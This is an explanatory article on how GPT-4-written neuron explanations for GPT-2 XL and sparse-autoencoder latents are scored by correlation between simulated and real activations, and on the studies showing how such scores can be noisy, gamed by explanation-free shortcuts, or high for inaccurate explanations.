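# Do high-scoring neuron explanations capture what neurons do? Evidence from human ratings and output-divergence tests

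## How neuron explanations are written and scored

A neuron explanation is a short text, such as "days of the week", that describes what one neuron in a neural network responds to. Researchers used to write these explanations by hand, but language models have too many neurons for people to explain them all this way. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's behaviour from the explanation alone.

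Researchers still use that score to compare methods and to pick out neurons they think they understand, but a high score may not mean that the explanation is right. One way to check is to ask people which explanations they prefer. Another is to replace a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and see how much the model's output changes.

### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "two cups", a good model gives "of" a high probability and "purple" a very low one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

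GPT models turn each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, does further calculation on the result. After the last layer, the model converts the list into next-token probabilities.

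The neurans in question sit in the MLPs.

Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. The model then multiplies this number by another set of fixed weights to update the list of numbers that later layers work on. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, 307,200 in all.

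Researchers can see all of this arithmetic, but nobody knows why it produces the behaviour, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things, which makes them harder to interpret. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

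One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many. Bricken and colleagues also show that mixing can lower a model's loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, even without superposition. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model gets that one right and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated situations.

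### Latents in place of neurons

A short text describes a polysemantic neuron poorly, so many later studies explain the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns a long list of patterns and reconstructs the activations as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a coefficient. Each pattern is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and its coefficient is its activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) train theirs to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which keeps most coefficients at zero on any given token.

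Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in this way. One of them then rated neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. They considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also found latents more interpretable than neurons, in a much larger comparison.

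A transcoder has nearly the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reconstruct its own input. It therefore imitates a step of the model's computation, again with only a few latents active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, inspected 50 latents of each kind without knowing which kind each was, and found a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder.

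The scoring procedure is the same for all of these. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in a network that gives one number per input, including neurons and latents.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues' procedure uses three models. The subject model contains the neurons to be explained, the explainer writes the explanations, and the simulator predicts activations from them. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

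A hypothetical neuron might activate on kitchen measures such as "cup", "teaspoon" and "pinch". To explain it, researchers first run the subject model over a large sample of text and record the neuron's activation on every token. According to Lee and colleagues, the sample for GPT-2 XL was 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and the explainer received the five with the highest activations. For the kitchen neuron, these would all be passages from recipes. The explainer receives each passage as a list of tokens with their activations: "two" 0, "cups" 10, "of" 0, "flour" 0. It might then output the explanation "units of measurement".

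The simulator now gets this explanation and some fresh excerpts, without the activations, and predicts a number for every token. Say that one excerpt contains "a cup of milk" and another "a mile before dawn":

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 9 | 9 |
| milk | 0 | 0 |
| mile | 0 | 8 |
| dawn | 0 | 0 |

The last step computes the correlation between the two columns. The score is 1 when simulated and real activations rise and fall together perfectly, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The mistake on "mile" lowers the score here, but it would have no effect if none of the scoring excerpts contained a word like "mile". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that scoring uses only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random.

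The score also depends on how the evidence is presented to the explainer. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt followed by its most activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but the format made no significant difference with GPT-4.

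*NeuronScope* (2026), a system of several cooperating models for explaining polysemantic neurons, still scores explanations by the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text.

### What GPT-4 made of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. It reports that over 1,000 neurons have explanations scoring at least 0.8, which means that, "according to GPT-4", they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. By either count, more than 99% of the explanations scored below 0.8. OpenAI states that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting.

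Typical scores were far below 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the work, that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 and that scores drop in deeper layers and in larger subject models. Lee and colleagues got about 0.12 for random neurons with GPT-4 as explainer, though they had to use a weaker simulator.

A low score is hard to interpret. The neuron may have no simple function, or it may have one that the explainer missed. According to OpenAI, people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. The simulator can also misapply a good explanation, and Atkinson and Feucht note that simulators had not reached human performance. These problems don't seem to apply to high scores, so it matters whether high scores can mislead.

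### The input side and the output side

"What a neuron does" can mean which texts activate it (the input side) or how its activation changes the model's predictions (the output side), and someone could know either one without knowing the other. For example, the kitchen neuron activates on "cup" and "pinch", and its effect might be to raise the probability that "of" comes next.

OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" fits both cases equally well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it pushes the model's output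 towards the concept of war. The link is that the unit promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The explainer of Bills and colleagues received only texts and activations, so its explanations describe only what activates a neuron. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that the later automated pipelines they reviewed had the same limitation. More recently, the explainer in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) receives both the activating texts and the tokens that a unit promotes. Its labelling instructions distinguish input features, output features and abstract features that are neither, but still treat the activating texts as the primary evidence.

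Precision and recall measure how well an explanation does on the input side. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit. Recall is the share of the inputs activating the unit that fit the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates on pets, which is to say on the first three:

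| Explanation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 |

An explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog", can still have high precision, and one that is too broad, such as "animal", can still have high recall, so neither measure is enough alone. "Units of measurement" is also too broad for the kitchen neuron. It has full recall but poor precision, because miles and volts fit the explanation but do not activate the neuron.

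Testing how a unit affects the model's output requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers overwrite the unit's activation while the model runs and observe what changes. They may set the activation to zero or, in mean ablation, to the unit's average. If setting the kitchen neuron to zero lowered the probability of "of" after "two cups" from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction must have depended on that neuron. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that activates on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the latent helps to produce words like "let's".

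### Two checks on the score

Bills and colleagues checked their score against human judgement and against the subject model's output. For the human check, contractors evaluated explanations to test whether people preferred those with higher scores. Atkinson and Feucht explain the reason for this check. An explanation might work as a kind of hidden code, with wording that helps the simulator but doesn't carry the same meaning for people. It would then score highly without explaining the neuron to a human reader.

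A rater who compares an explanation with marked-up excerpts can judge the input side, but only for the inputs in those excerpts. Judging the output side requires other evidence, such as the tokens that a unit promotes. Bricken and colleagues' rating scheme also covered whether these tokens were consistent with the explanation.

For the output check, the researchers run the subject model with the neuron's simulated activations in place of its real ones and measure how much the next-token probabilities change, relative to the change from mean ablation. With the explanation "units of measurement", the simulator would give the kitchen neuron a high activation on "mile". The model would then put too much probability on "of" after "mile", which would worsen the explanation's score. A mistake on a token where the neuron has little influence would barely affect the score.

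This check therefore uses the model's output only to weigh errors in an explanation's account of which inputs activate the neuron, so it cannot establish that the explanation describes the neuron's effect. For example, the explanation "kitchen measures" could preserve the output perfectly without telling a reader that the neuron makes "of" more likely.

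## What the correlation score measures

How much a high correlation score reveals about a neuron depends on the formula and on the choice of excerpts.

### From levels to a score

OpenAI prompts the simulator, GPT-4, to predict each token's activation level as a whole number from 0 to 10, and tells it that most activations will be 0. Because GPT-4 is a language model, it gives each level a probability. The scoring code averages the levels, weighted by probability, to get an expected level. If GPT-4 puts 10% on level 0, 70% on level 1 and 20% on level 2, the expected level is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1.

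The code then pools the tokens of all the excerpts into one long list. Write *a* for the real activation on a token and *p* for the expected level, with *ā* and *p̄* for their averages over the whole list. The score is the Pearson correlation, where Σ means a sum over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ]

The numerator is large when tokens with above-average activations also have above-average predictions. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1.

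According to comments in *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, a file in OpenAI's released code, pooling excerpts is not the same as scoring each one separately and averaging the results, and the score can be undefined. For example, if the simulator predicts 0 everywhere, the denominator is zero. The file also defines R² and a measure based on absolute errors, but the correlation is the default.

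The 0–10 scale is arbitrary, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the correlation. If every prediction is tripled, every difference p − p̄ triples too, so the top and bottom of the formula both triple and the score stays the same. Adding 5 to every prediction also raises the average by 5, so the differences don't change. Chen (2026) proves this in general in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, and notes that the calibration step in OpenAI's pipeline, which converts levels into real activation values, cannot change the score as long as the fitted line slopes upwards.

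The correlation score does not measure whether the predicted activations are the right size. If a neuron's real activations on three tokens are 90, 0 and 0, the predictions 1, 0 and 0 get a perfect score. Size matters when researchers put the predicted activations into the subject model. Other distortions lower the score, but sometimes only slightly. If the real activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1 and 4, the correlation is still 0.96.

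### An example with ten tokens

Suppose a neuron fires on one token out of ten, with an activation of 1. The simulator predicts 1 on that token and on one other. The average real activation is 0.1 and the average prediction is 0.2.

| Tokens | Real | Predicted | (a − ā)(p − p̄) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token, correct prediction | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 1 token, false alarm | 0 | 1 | −0.1 × 0.8 = −0.08 |
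| 8 tokens, correct zeros | 0 | 0 | −0.1 × −0.2 = 0.02 each |

The numerator is 0.72 − 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.80. The squared differences add up to 0.90 for the real activations and 1.60 for the predictions, so the denominator is √(0.90 × 1.60) = 1.20. The score is 0.80 / 1.20 ≈ 0.67, even though half of the predicted activations are wrong.

The score rises slightly with more silent tokens, so the same single false alarm among a thousand tokens gives 0.71. When activations are either on or off and most tokens are silent, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall), which here is √(0.5 × 1). By this formula, an explanation with full recall could reach OpenAI's mark of 0.8 with a precision of only 0.64, so more than a third of its predicted activations would be false alarms.

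The formula treats precision and recall alike. If the neuron fired on two tokens and the simulator found only one of them, the score would again be 0.67. You can't tell from the score alone whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. In practice, the score may penalize broad explanations too little. The research group EleutherAI warns that a simulator could mark the word "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

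Real activations also vary in size, and the largest ones dominate the score because the formula multiplies differences from the average. If a neuron has one activation of 10, five activations of 1 and zeros elsewhere across a hundred tokens, a simulator that predicts only the 10 misses five of the six nonzero activations and still scores 0.98. This is a problem only if the weak activations matter to the subject model, which the score does not measure.

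Correlation is still a reasonable choice compared with the alternatives. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics, and correlation was one of only five that passed both of their basic sanity checks.

### Why half the excerpts are top excerpts

Random text shows how a neuron normally behaves, but it can be a poor test of an explanation because many units are inactive almost all the time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that activates only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, which would leave the explanation untested.

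Ten excerpts of 64 tokens contain 640 tokens. If activations were scattered independently, the chance that these tokens include at least one activation would be about 6%. If they include none, all the real values are equal and the correlation is undefined. If they include only one, the whole score depends on whether the simulator gets that token right.

OpenAI's top-and-random sampling avoids this problem by mixing five top excerpts with five random ones. The top excerpts guarantee some activations to predict, while the random ones supply ordinary text, where a good explanation should lead the simulator to predict mostly zeros. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does, and that top-and-random scores let researchers test the method as if that problem were already solved.

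The drawback is that this mix of top-activating and random excerpts doesn't represent ordinary text. A neuron that normally fires once in 10,000 tokens might fire ten times in a sample of 640. Excerpts with moderate activations have little effect on the score, because they don't rank among the top excerpts and are too rare to turn up often at random. A high score shows that the explanation fits the neuron's strongest activations and doesn't produce many false alarms in a few hundred tokens of other text. Bills and colleagues warn that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the sample, because they "are simply describing a correlation".

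### Within and between excerpts

Top excerpts have much higher average activations than random ones, so a predictor can also score fairly well on the mix just by distinguishing the two kinds of excerpt, without identifying which tokens matter.

In the four-token excerpt "cup or pinch of", the kitchen neuron's activations are 6, 0, 6 and 0. In another four-token excerpt, "dawn over the hills", they are all 0. A predictor that gives 1 to every token in the first excerpt and 0 to every token in the second has a correlation of 0.58 with the real activations, even though it rates "or" as highly as "cup".

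Chen shows how to separate the two kinds of success. Each activation equals the average for its excerpt plus the token's difference from that average. The differences within an excerpt add up to zero, so when the correlation formula multiplies everything out, the terms that mix averages with differences cancel. What remains is one part for tokens within excerpts and one for the excerpt averages:

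r = W √(1 − η²) √(1 − θ²) + B η θ

- *W* is the correlation between real and predicted differences within excerpts.
- *B* is the correlation between real and predicted excerpt averages, with longer excerpts counting for more.
- *η* measures how much of the variation in real activations lies between excerpts. Its square is the between-excerpt share.
- *θ* measures the same thing for the predictions.

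In the kitchen example, the real activations have a total squared variation of 54, of which 18 comes from the difference between the two excerpt averages. So η² is 1/3 and η is 0.58, the same as the score of the predictor that ignored the tokens. When a predictor gives every token in an excerpt the same number, θ is 1, the within-excerpt part disappears and the score is B × η. Such a predictor can therefore score at most η, which it reaches by predicting each excerpt's true average.

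To see how much this matters, Chen sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, which includes the scoring excerpts, the real activations and GPT-4's simulated activations. The simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones, while the average η was 0.288, so someone who knew only each excerpt's average activation would have scored much higher than GPT-4.

That predictor requires the true averages, but a much cruder rule also beat GPT-4. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token scored 0.227 on average and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen came up with this rule after looking at the data, so the comparison somewhat favors it. The result shows that a rule can average 0.227 on this test without any information about what the neuron responds to. It doesn't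 show that GPT-4 took a shortcut, because GPT-4 didn't have access to the order of the excerpts.

Success at predicting differences between excerpts can reflect real information about the neuron. For example, a simulator given the explanation "kitchen measures" would correctly predict more activations in a recipe than in a news report. But the vaguer explanation "recipes" would also get this part of the score, without identifying which words in a recipe activate the neuron.

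The formula also limits the shortcut's effect, because the between-excerpt part of a score can never exceed η. For a neuron with the average η of 0.288, a score of 0.8 would need at least 0.51 from tokens within excerpts. Some neurons have a higher η, such as those that stay active throughout their top excerpts, but in general the shortcut casts more doubt on low and middling scores than on very high ones.

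The same split can be used to compare simulators. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations for the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text. Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 more than GPT-4, mostly because it was better at telling active excerpts from quiet ones. The between-excerpt part accounted for 0.027 of the lead and the within-excerpt part for 0.010. Jev had no lead when Chen compared the order of activations rather than their values. The average rank correlation was 0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4.

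### Rules that ignore the explanation

Predicting from excerpt order is an explanation-free baseline, a rule that makes predictions without using the explanation or even the text. If such a rule scores as well as a simulator, the simulator's score is poor evidence for the explanation. A related control is to shuffle the explanations so that the simulator gets one written for a different neuron. Any score the simulator still achieves must come from something other than the right explanation.

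A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail the other. On the 400 neurons, shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's score from 0.197 to 0.017, so Jev was clearly using them. But 0.197 is below the excerpt-order rule's score of 0.227. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the explanation-free rules and falls to their level or lower when the explanations are shuffled.

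Other test sets contain different shortcuts. Neuronpedia, a website that collects latents and their explanations, stores short text snippets for each latent. Chen examined 500 random latents from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. The snippets are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating snippets. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.732. Jev, using the real explanations, scored 0.478 on the 49 latents that Chen later used for comparison.

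Neuronpedia also stores results from fuzzing, which have the same problem. In this test, a language model gets snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating snippets) of 0.979. Language models given the explanations averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the non-activating snippets were placed at random, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, still above the models' average but no longer by a clear margin.

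Chen also trained a small network to use a latent's explanation to predict which tokens activate it, using the stored snippets of 360 latents. On 100 new latents, its correlation averaged 0.526. An identical network trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On ordinary text, the first network's correlation dropped to 0.193. A simulator trained on snippets like these could easily learn mostly what the snippets look like.

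For a fairer test, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text for 49 of the latents, usually ten per latent, with five containing an activation at a random position and five chosen at random. Position was now of little use. Even the best single position, which Chen picked after seeing the results, scored only 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and did better with the real explanation on 46 of the 49 latents. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences within windows and 0.045 from differences between them.

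Using OpenAI's original method of reading out predictions, an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones on the same windows. So simulators get information from explanations, including information about individual tokens. But with the same explanations, Jev scored only 0.331 on these windows, compared with 0.478 on the snippets. The centred peaks may not account for the whole gap, because the snippets are shorter and include a smaller share of non-activating text.

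### Effects on the ranking

A shortcut that raised every score equally would make the scores too high but keep their order, so researchers could still use them to pick out the best-explained latents. Chen tested this on the 49 latents by comparing their rankings by Jev's scores on the stored snippets, Jev's scores on the natural windows, and the middle-token rule's scores.

The snippet scores had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the natural-window scores and 0.512 with the middle-token rule. If the centred peaks were driving the ranking, the correlation with the middle-token rule should have been higher. Using a criterion fixed in advance, Chen concluded that the snippet scores reflect the cropping, but that the test had not shown that the cropping reorders the latents.

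This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was small, with one scorer and one sparse autoencoder. Chen also tried the criterion on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences. The criterion detected a problem only once cropping had a weight of about 0.6, so it could have missed a smaller reshuffling.

Choosing the best of several explanations for one latent is harder. Chen scored 105 explanations of the 49 latents, and the same explanation scored highest on both the snippets and the natural windows for 36 latents. The winners differed for the other 13, but when Chen split either set of excerpts in half, the two halves produced different winners roughly as often. With so few excerpts, the score was too noisy to choose reliably between explanations, whether or not cropping had an effect.

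### Changing the corpus or the draw

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies this noise. The researchers repeatedly scored latents from sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus (the texts that supply the excerpts), the random draw of activating excerpts from a corpus, the explainer, or the wording of the explanation.

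Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means that the scores say almost nothing lasting about which latents have better explanations. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. For the correlation score, they found:

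| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of activating excerpts | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.155 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.435 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860 | 0.930 |

Paraphrasing an explanation made little difference to its score, which suggests that the simulator responds to the meaning rather than to particular words. However, two draws of excerpts from the same corpus showed essentially no agreement about which latents scored well. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random selections would, or less.

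Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent might respond to something that is common in computer code and rare on Wikipedia. But this doesn't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The overlap between their top tens was also below chance, at 0.68 times the expected amount.

Average scores hide this variation. Across four corpora, the average for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.567 and 0.705, so a researcher who looked only at averages would think the measurement was fairly steady. Averages are also unreliable for comparing sparse autoencoder designs, because the draw accounted for 59% of the total variation in the correlation score on Pythia-160M, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

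Van der Ben and colleagues found almost no consistency between draws, which looks much worse than Chen's result. Chen split the excerpts in half and estimated that random variation alone would still allow rank correlations of around 0.9 between sets. The two studies differ in subject models, scorers and excerpts, and Chen kept the explanations fixed throughout. Neither study shows which of these differences is responsible. Van der Ben and colleagues also used one layer per model and at most 267 latents per condition, and they call their variance estimates approximate. It is therefore too early to say that correlation scores are always this unstable, but a score from a single draw could be.

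The instability matters most when researchers select neurons by their scores. Each of OpenAI's 307,200 published scores is based on only ten excerpts, so some neurons will score above 0.8 partly because their excerpts happened to suit the explanation. These neurons would tend to score lower on a new sample of excerpts, but it is impossible to tell from the published scores how many there are.

Selection is even stronger when a system rewrites explanations to raise the score. *NeuronScope* has a language model read the earlier explanations with their scores and propose a better one, over about five rounds. This raised average scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested, across three subject models. A new wording can score higher because it describes the neuron better or because it fits the excerpts used for scoring. To tell these apart, researchers need to score the final explanation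 on excerpts not used in the rewriting, preferably several samples of them.

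## Wrong explanations that score well

Scoring an explanation on more excerpts makes the score steadier, but the explanation can still be wrong in ways that ordinary text rarely exposes.

### A neuron that fires only on "2000"

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but whose explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". On a test that includes both years equally often, the explanation has a precision of 0.5.

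OpenAI's scoring method would probably miss this error. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the simulator predicts the neuron's activation there correctly. The error affects the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share *q* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. For example, if 0.1% of excerpts contain it, the chance is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the simulator can predict every token correctly and the false explanation can get a perfect score.

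A random excerpt that happens to contain "2001" lowers the score only slightly. If each of the five top excerpts contains "2000" once and one random excerpt contains "2001" once, the simulator makes five correct predictions and one false alarm. Its precision is then 5/6 and its recall is 1, so the score is about √(5/6), or 0.91. The score would fall below 0.8 only if three of the five random excerpts contained "2001", and the chance of that is about one in 100 million.

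This calculation ignores the top excerpts. Text that mentions 2000 is more likely than other text to mention 2001, so the real chance of catching this error is higher than 0.5%. But many errors involve words from other kinds of text. The kitchen neuron's top excerpts are all recipes, which rarely mention miles or volts, so the explanation "units of measurement" could easily score well.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

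To find out how common such errors are, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on words and phrases that fit the explanation, and on no others.

In the test for false predictions, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. Precision is the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. In the test for missed activations, texts that activated the neuron were taken from a large corpus, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation. Recall is the share that fit. For the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", about half of the sentences in the precision test should contain "2001", so the error would be obvious.

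The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. In other words, about a third of the predicted activations didn't happen, and the explanations missed half of the activations that did. The F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2PR / (P + R), averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real explanations did contain information about their neurons. But the original score was no guide to which of the 300 were more accurate: its correlation with F1 was about −0.1. (The researchers also intervened on neurons, and found little evidence that they affect the model's output as their explanations suggest.)

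The explanation "days of the week" was both too narrow and too broad for one neuron. The neuron also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it didn't activate on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words for big changes, such as "drastic" and "major".

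Huang and colleagues inspected by hand 100 explanations that missed some of their neuron's activations. In at least six, the neuron also responded to the opposite of the stated concept. In most cases, the missed activations were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect if the neurons were polysemantic and each explanation covered only one meaning.

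### What the audit leaves open

Counting every activation above zero is a harsh test of recall, because an activation of 0.01 on an unrelated word counts as much as an activation of 10. OpenAI had said only that its best explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. A higher threshold would remove many weak activations on unrelated words and so raise recall. It would also remove weak activations on words that fit the explanation, which would lower precision.

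The researchers also fitted a cut-off for each neuron from data, which raised the average F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. The same fitting raised the score for randomly paired explanations from 0 to 0.29. The zero threshold therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor results.

The correlation of −0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1. A measure can be useful over its whole range without ranking the top cases well. Noise in both quantities also pulls the correlation towards zero, and with 300 cases its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.21 to 0.01. The audit shows that a score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it doesn't test whether explanations scoring 0.9 are better than those scoring 0.2.

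The test sentences are another possible source of error, since GPT-3.5 wrote them. Huang and colleagues checked them by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the bad and ambiguous ones. But the sentences are short and artificial, and all 20 words count equally, however rare they are. If a neuron explained as "colour-related words" misses "magenta", that counts as much as missing "red", although "red" is far more common in real text. Some explanations could have higher precision on natural text than in the audit.

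It is also often unclear what an explanation covers. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Given an explanation like "mentions of pizza and related food items", GPT-3.5 might count pasta while the simulator might not. Such differences could cause some of the audit's errors, though a person using the explanation would face the same problem.

### Adding and removing labels

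Huang and colleagues tested particular explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues instead tested the scoring methods. They took a correct explanation, damaged it in a known way and checked whether its score fell.

They represent an explanation as a list of labels, with a 1 for each input that fits it and a 0 for the rest. In their example of the pets neuron, only the first three of the six pictures show pets (two dogs and a cat), so the correct explanation, "pet", has the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

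The Missing Labels Test randomly changes about half of the 1s to 0s to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, as when removing the cat's label turns "pet" into "dog". The Extra Labels Test about doubles the number of 1s by adding more at random, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. With six pictures, that turns "pet" into "animal". Precision fails the first test because "dog" and "pet" both have a precision of 1. Recall fails the second because "animal" and "pet" both have a recall of 1.

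A metric passes if the damage lowers its score by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. This is a lenient standard because the required drop is so small. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and on real neurons in eight settings, six with image models and two with language models.

The Pearson correlation passes both tests when researchers compute it on all the data. On the real neurons, removing labels lowered the score in 99.4% of cases, and adding labels lowered it in 99.9%. With top-and-random sampling, the figures were 87.8% and 60.3%. For output neurons of GPT-2 XL, adding labels always lowered the full-data correlation but lowered the sampled correlation only 50.7% of the time.

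A larger collection shows why the same formula can both pass and fail. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 pictures show pets and another 100 show other animals. On the full collection, "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its correlation with the pets neuron is about √0.5, or 0.71. "Pet" scores 1, so the correlation clearly separates the two explanations.

Oikarinen and colleagues' version of top-and-random sampling uses 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. The top 25 are all pets, which fit both explanations. Each random picture has a 0.1% chance of showing an animal that isn't a pet, so the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. The other 97.5% of samples contain no picture on which "animal" and "pet" make different predictions, so any scoring formula gives both explanations the same score.

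The simulations match this reasoning closely. The table gives the share of runs in which adding false labels lowered the correlation:

| Inputs that activate the neuron | All data | Top-and-random sample | Predicted for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.25% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − f)²⁵, where *f* is the share of inputs that activate the neuron. The problem is worst for units that rarely activate, which sparse autoencoders are designed to produce.

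Random labels only roughly imitate a broader concept, since the inputs that wrongly fit a real explanation usually resemble the ones that rightly fit it. For an image classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The sampled correlation then fell in 70.1% of cases, compared with 47.5% with random labels, while the full-data correlation fell in 99.6%. Real over-broad explanations are somewhat easier to detect than the random-label test suggests, but the sampled score still misses many of them.

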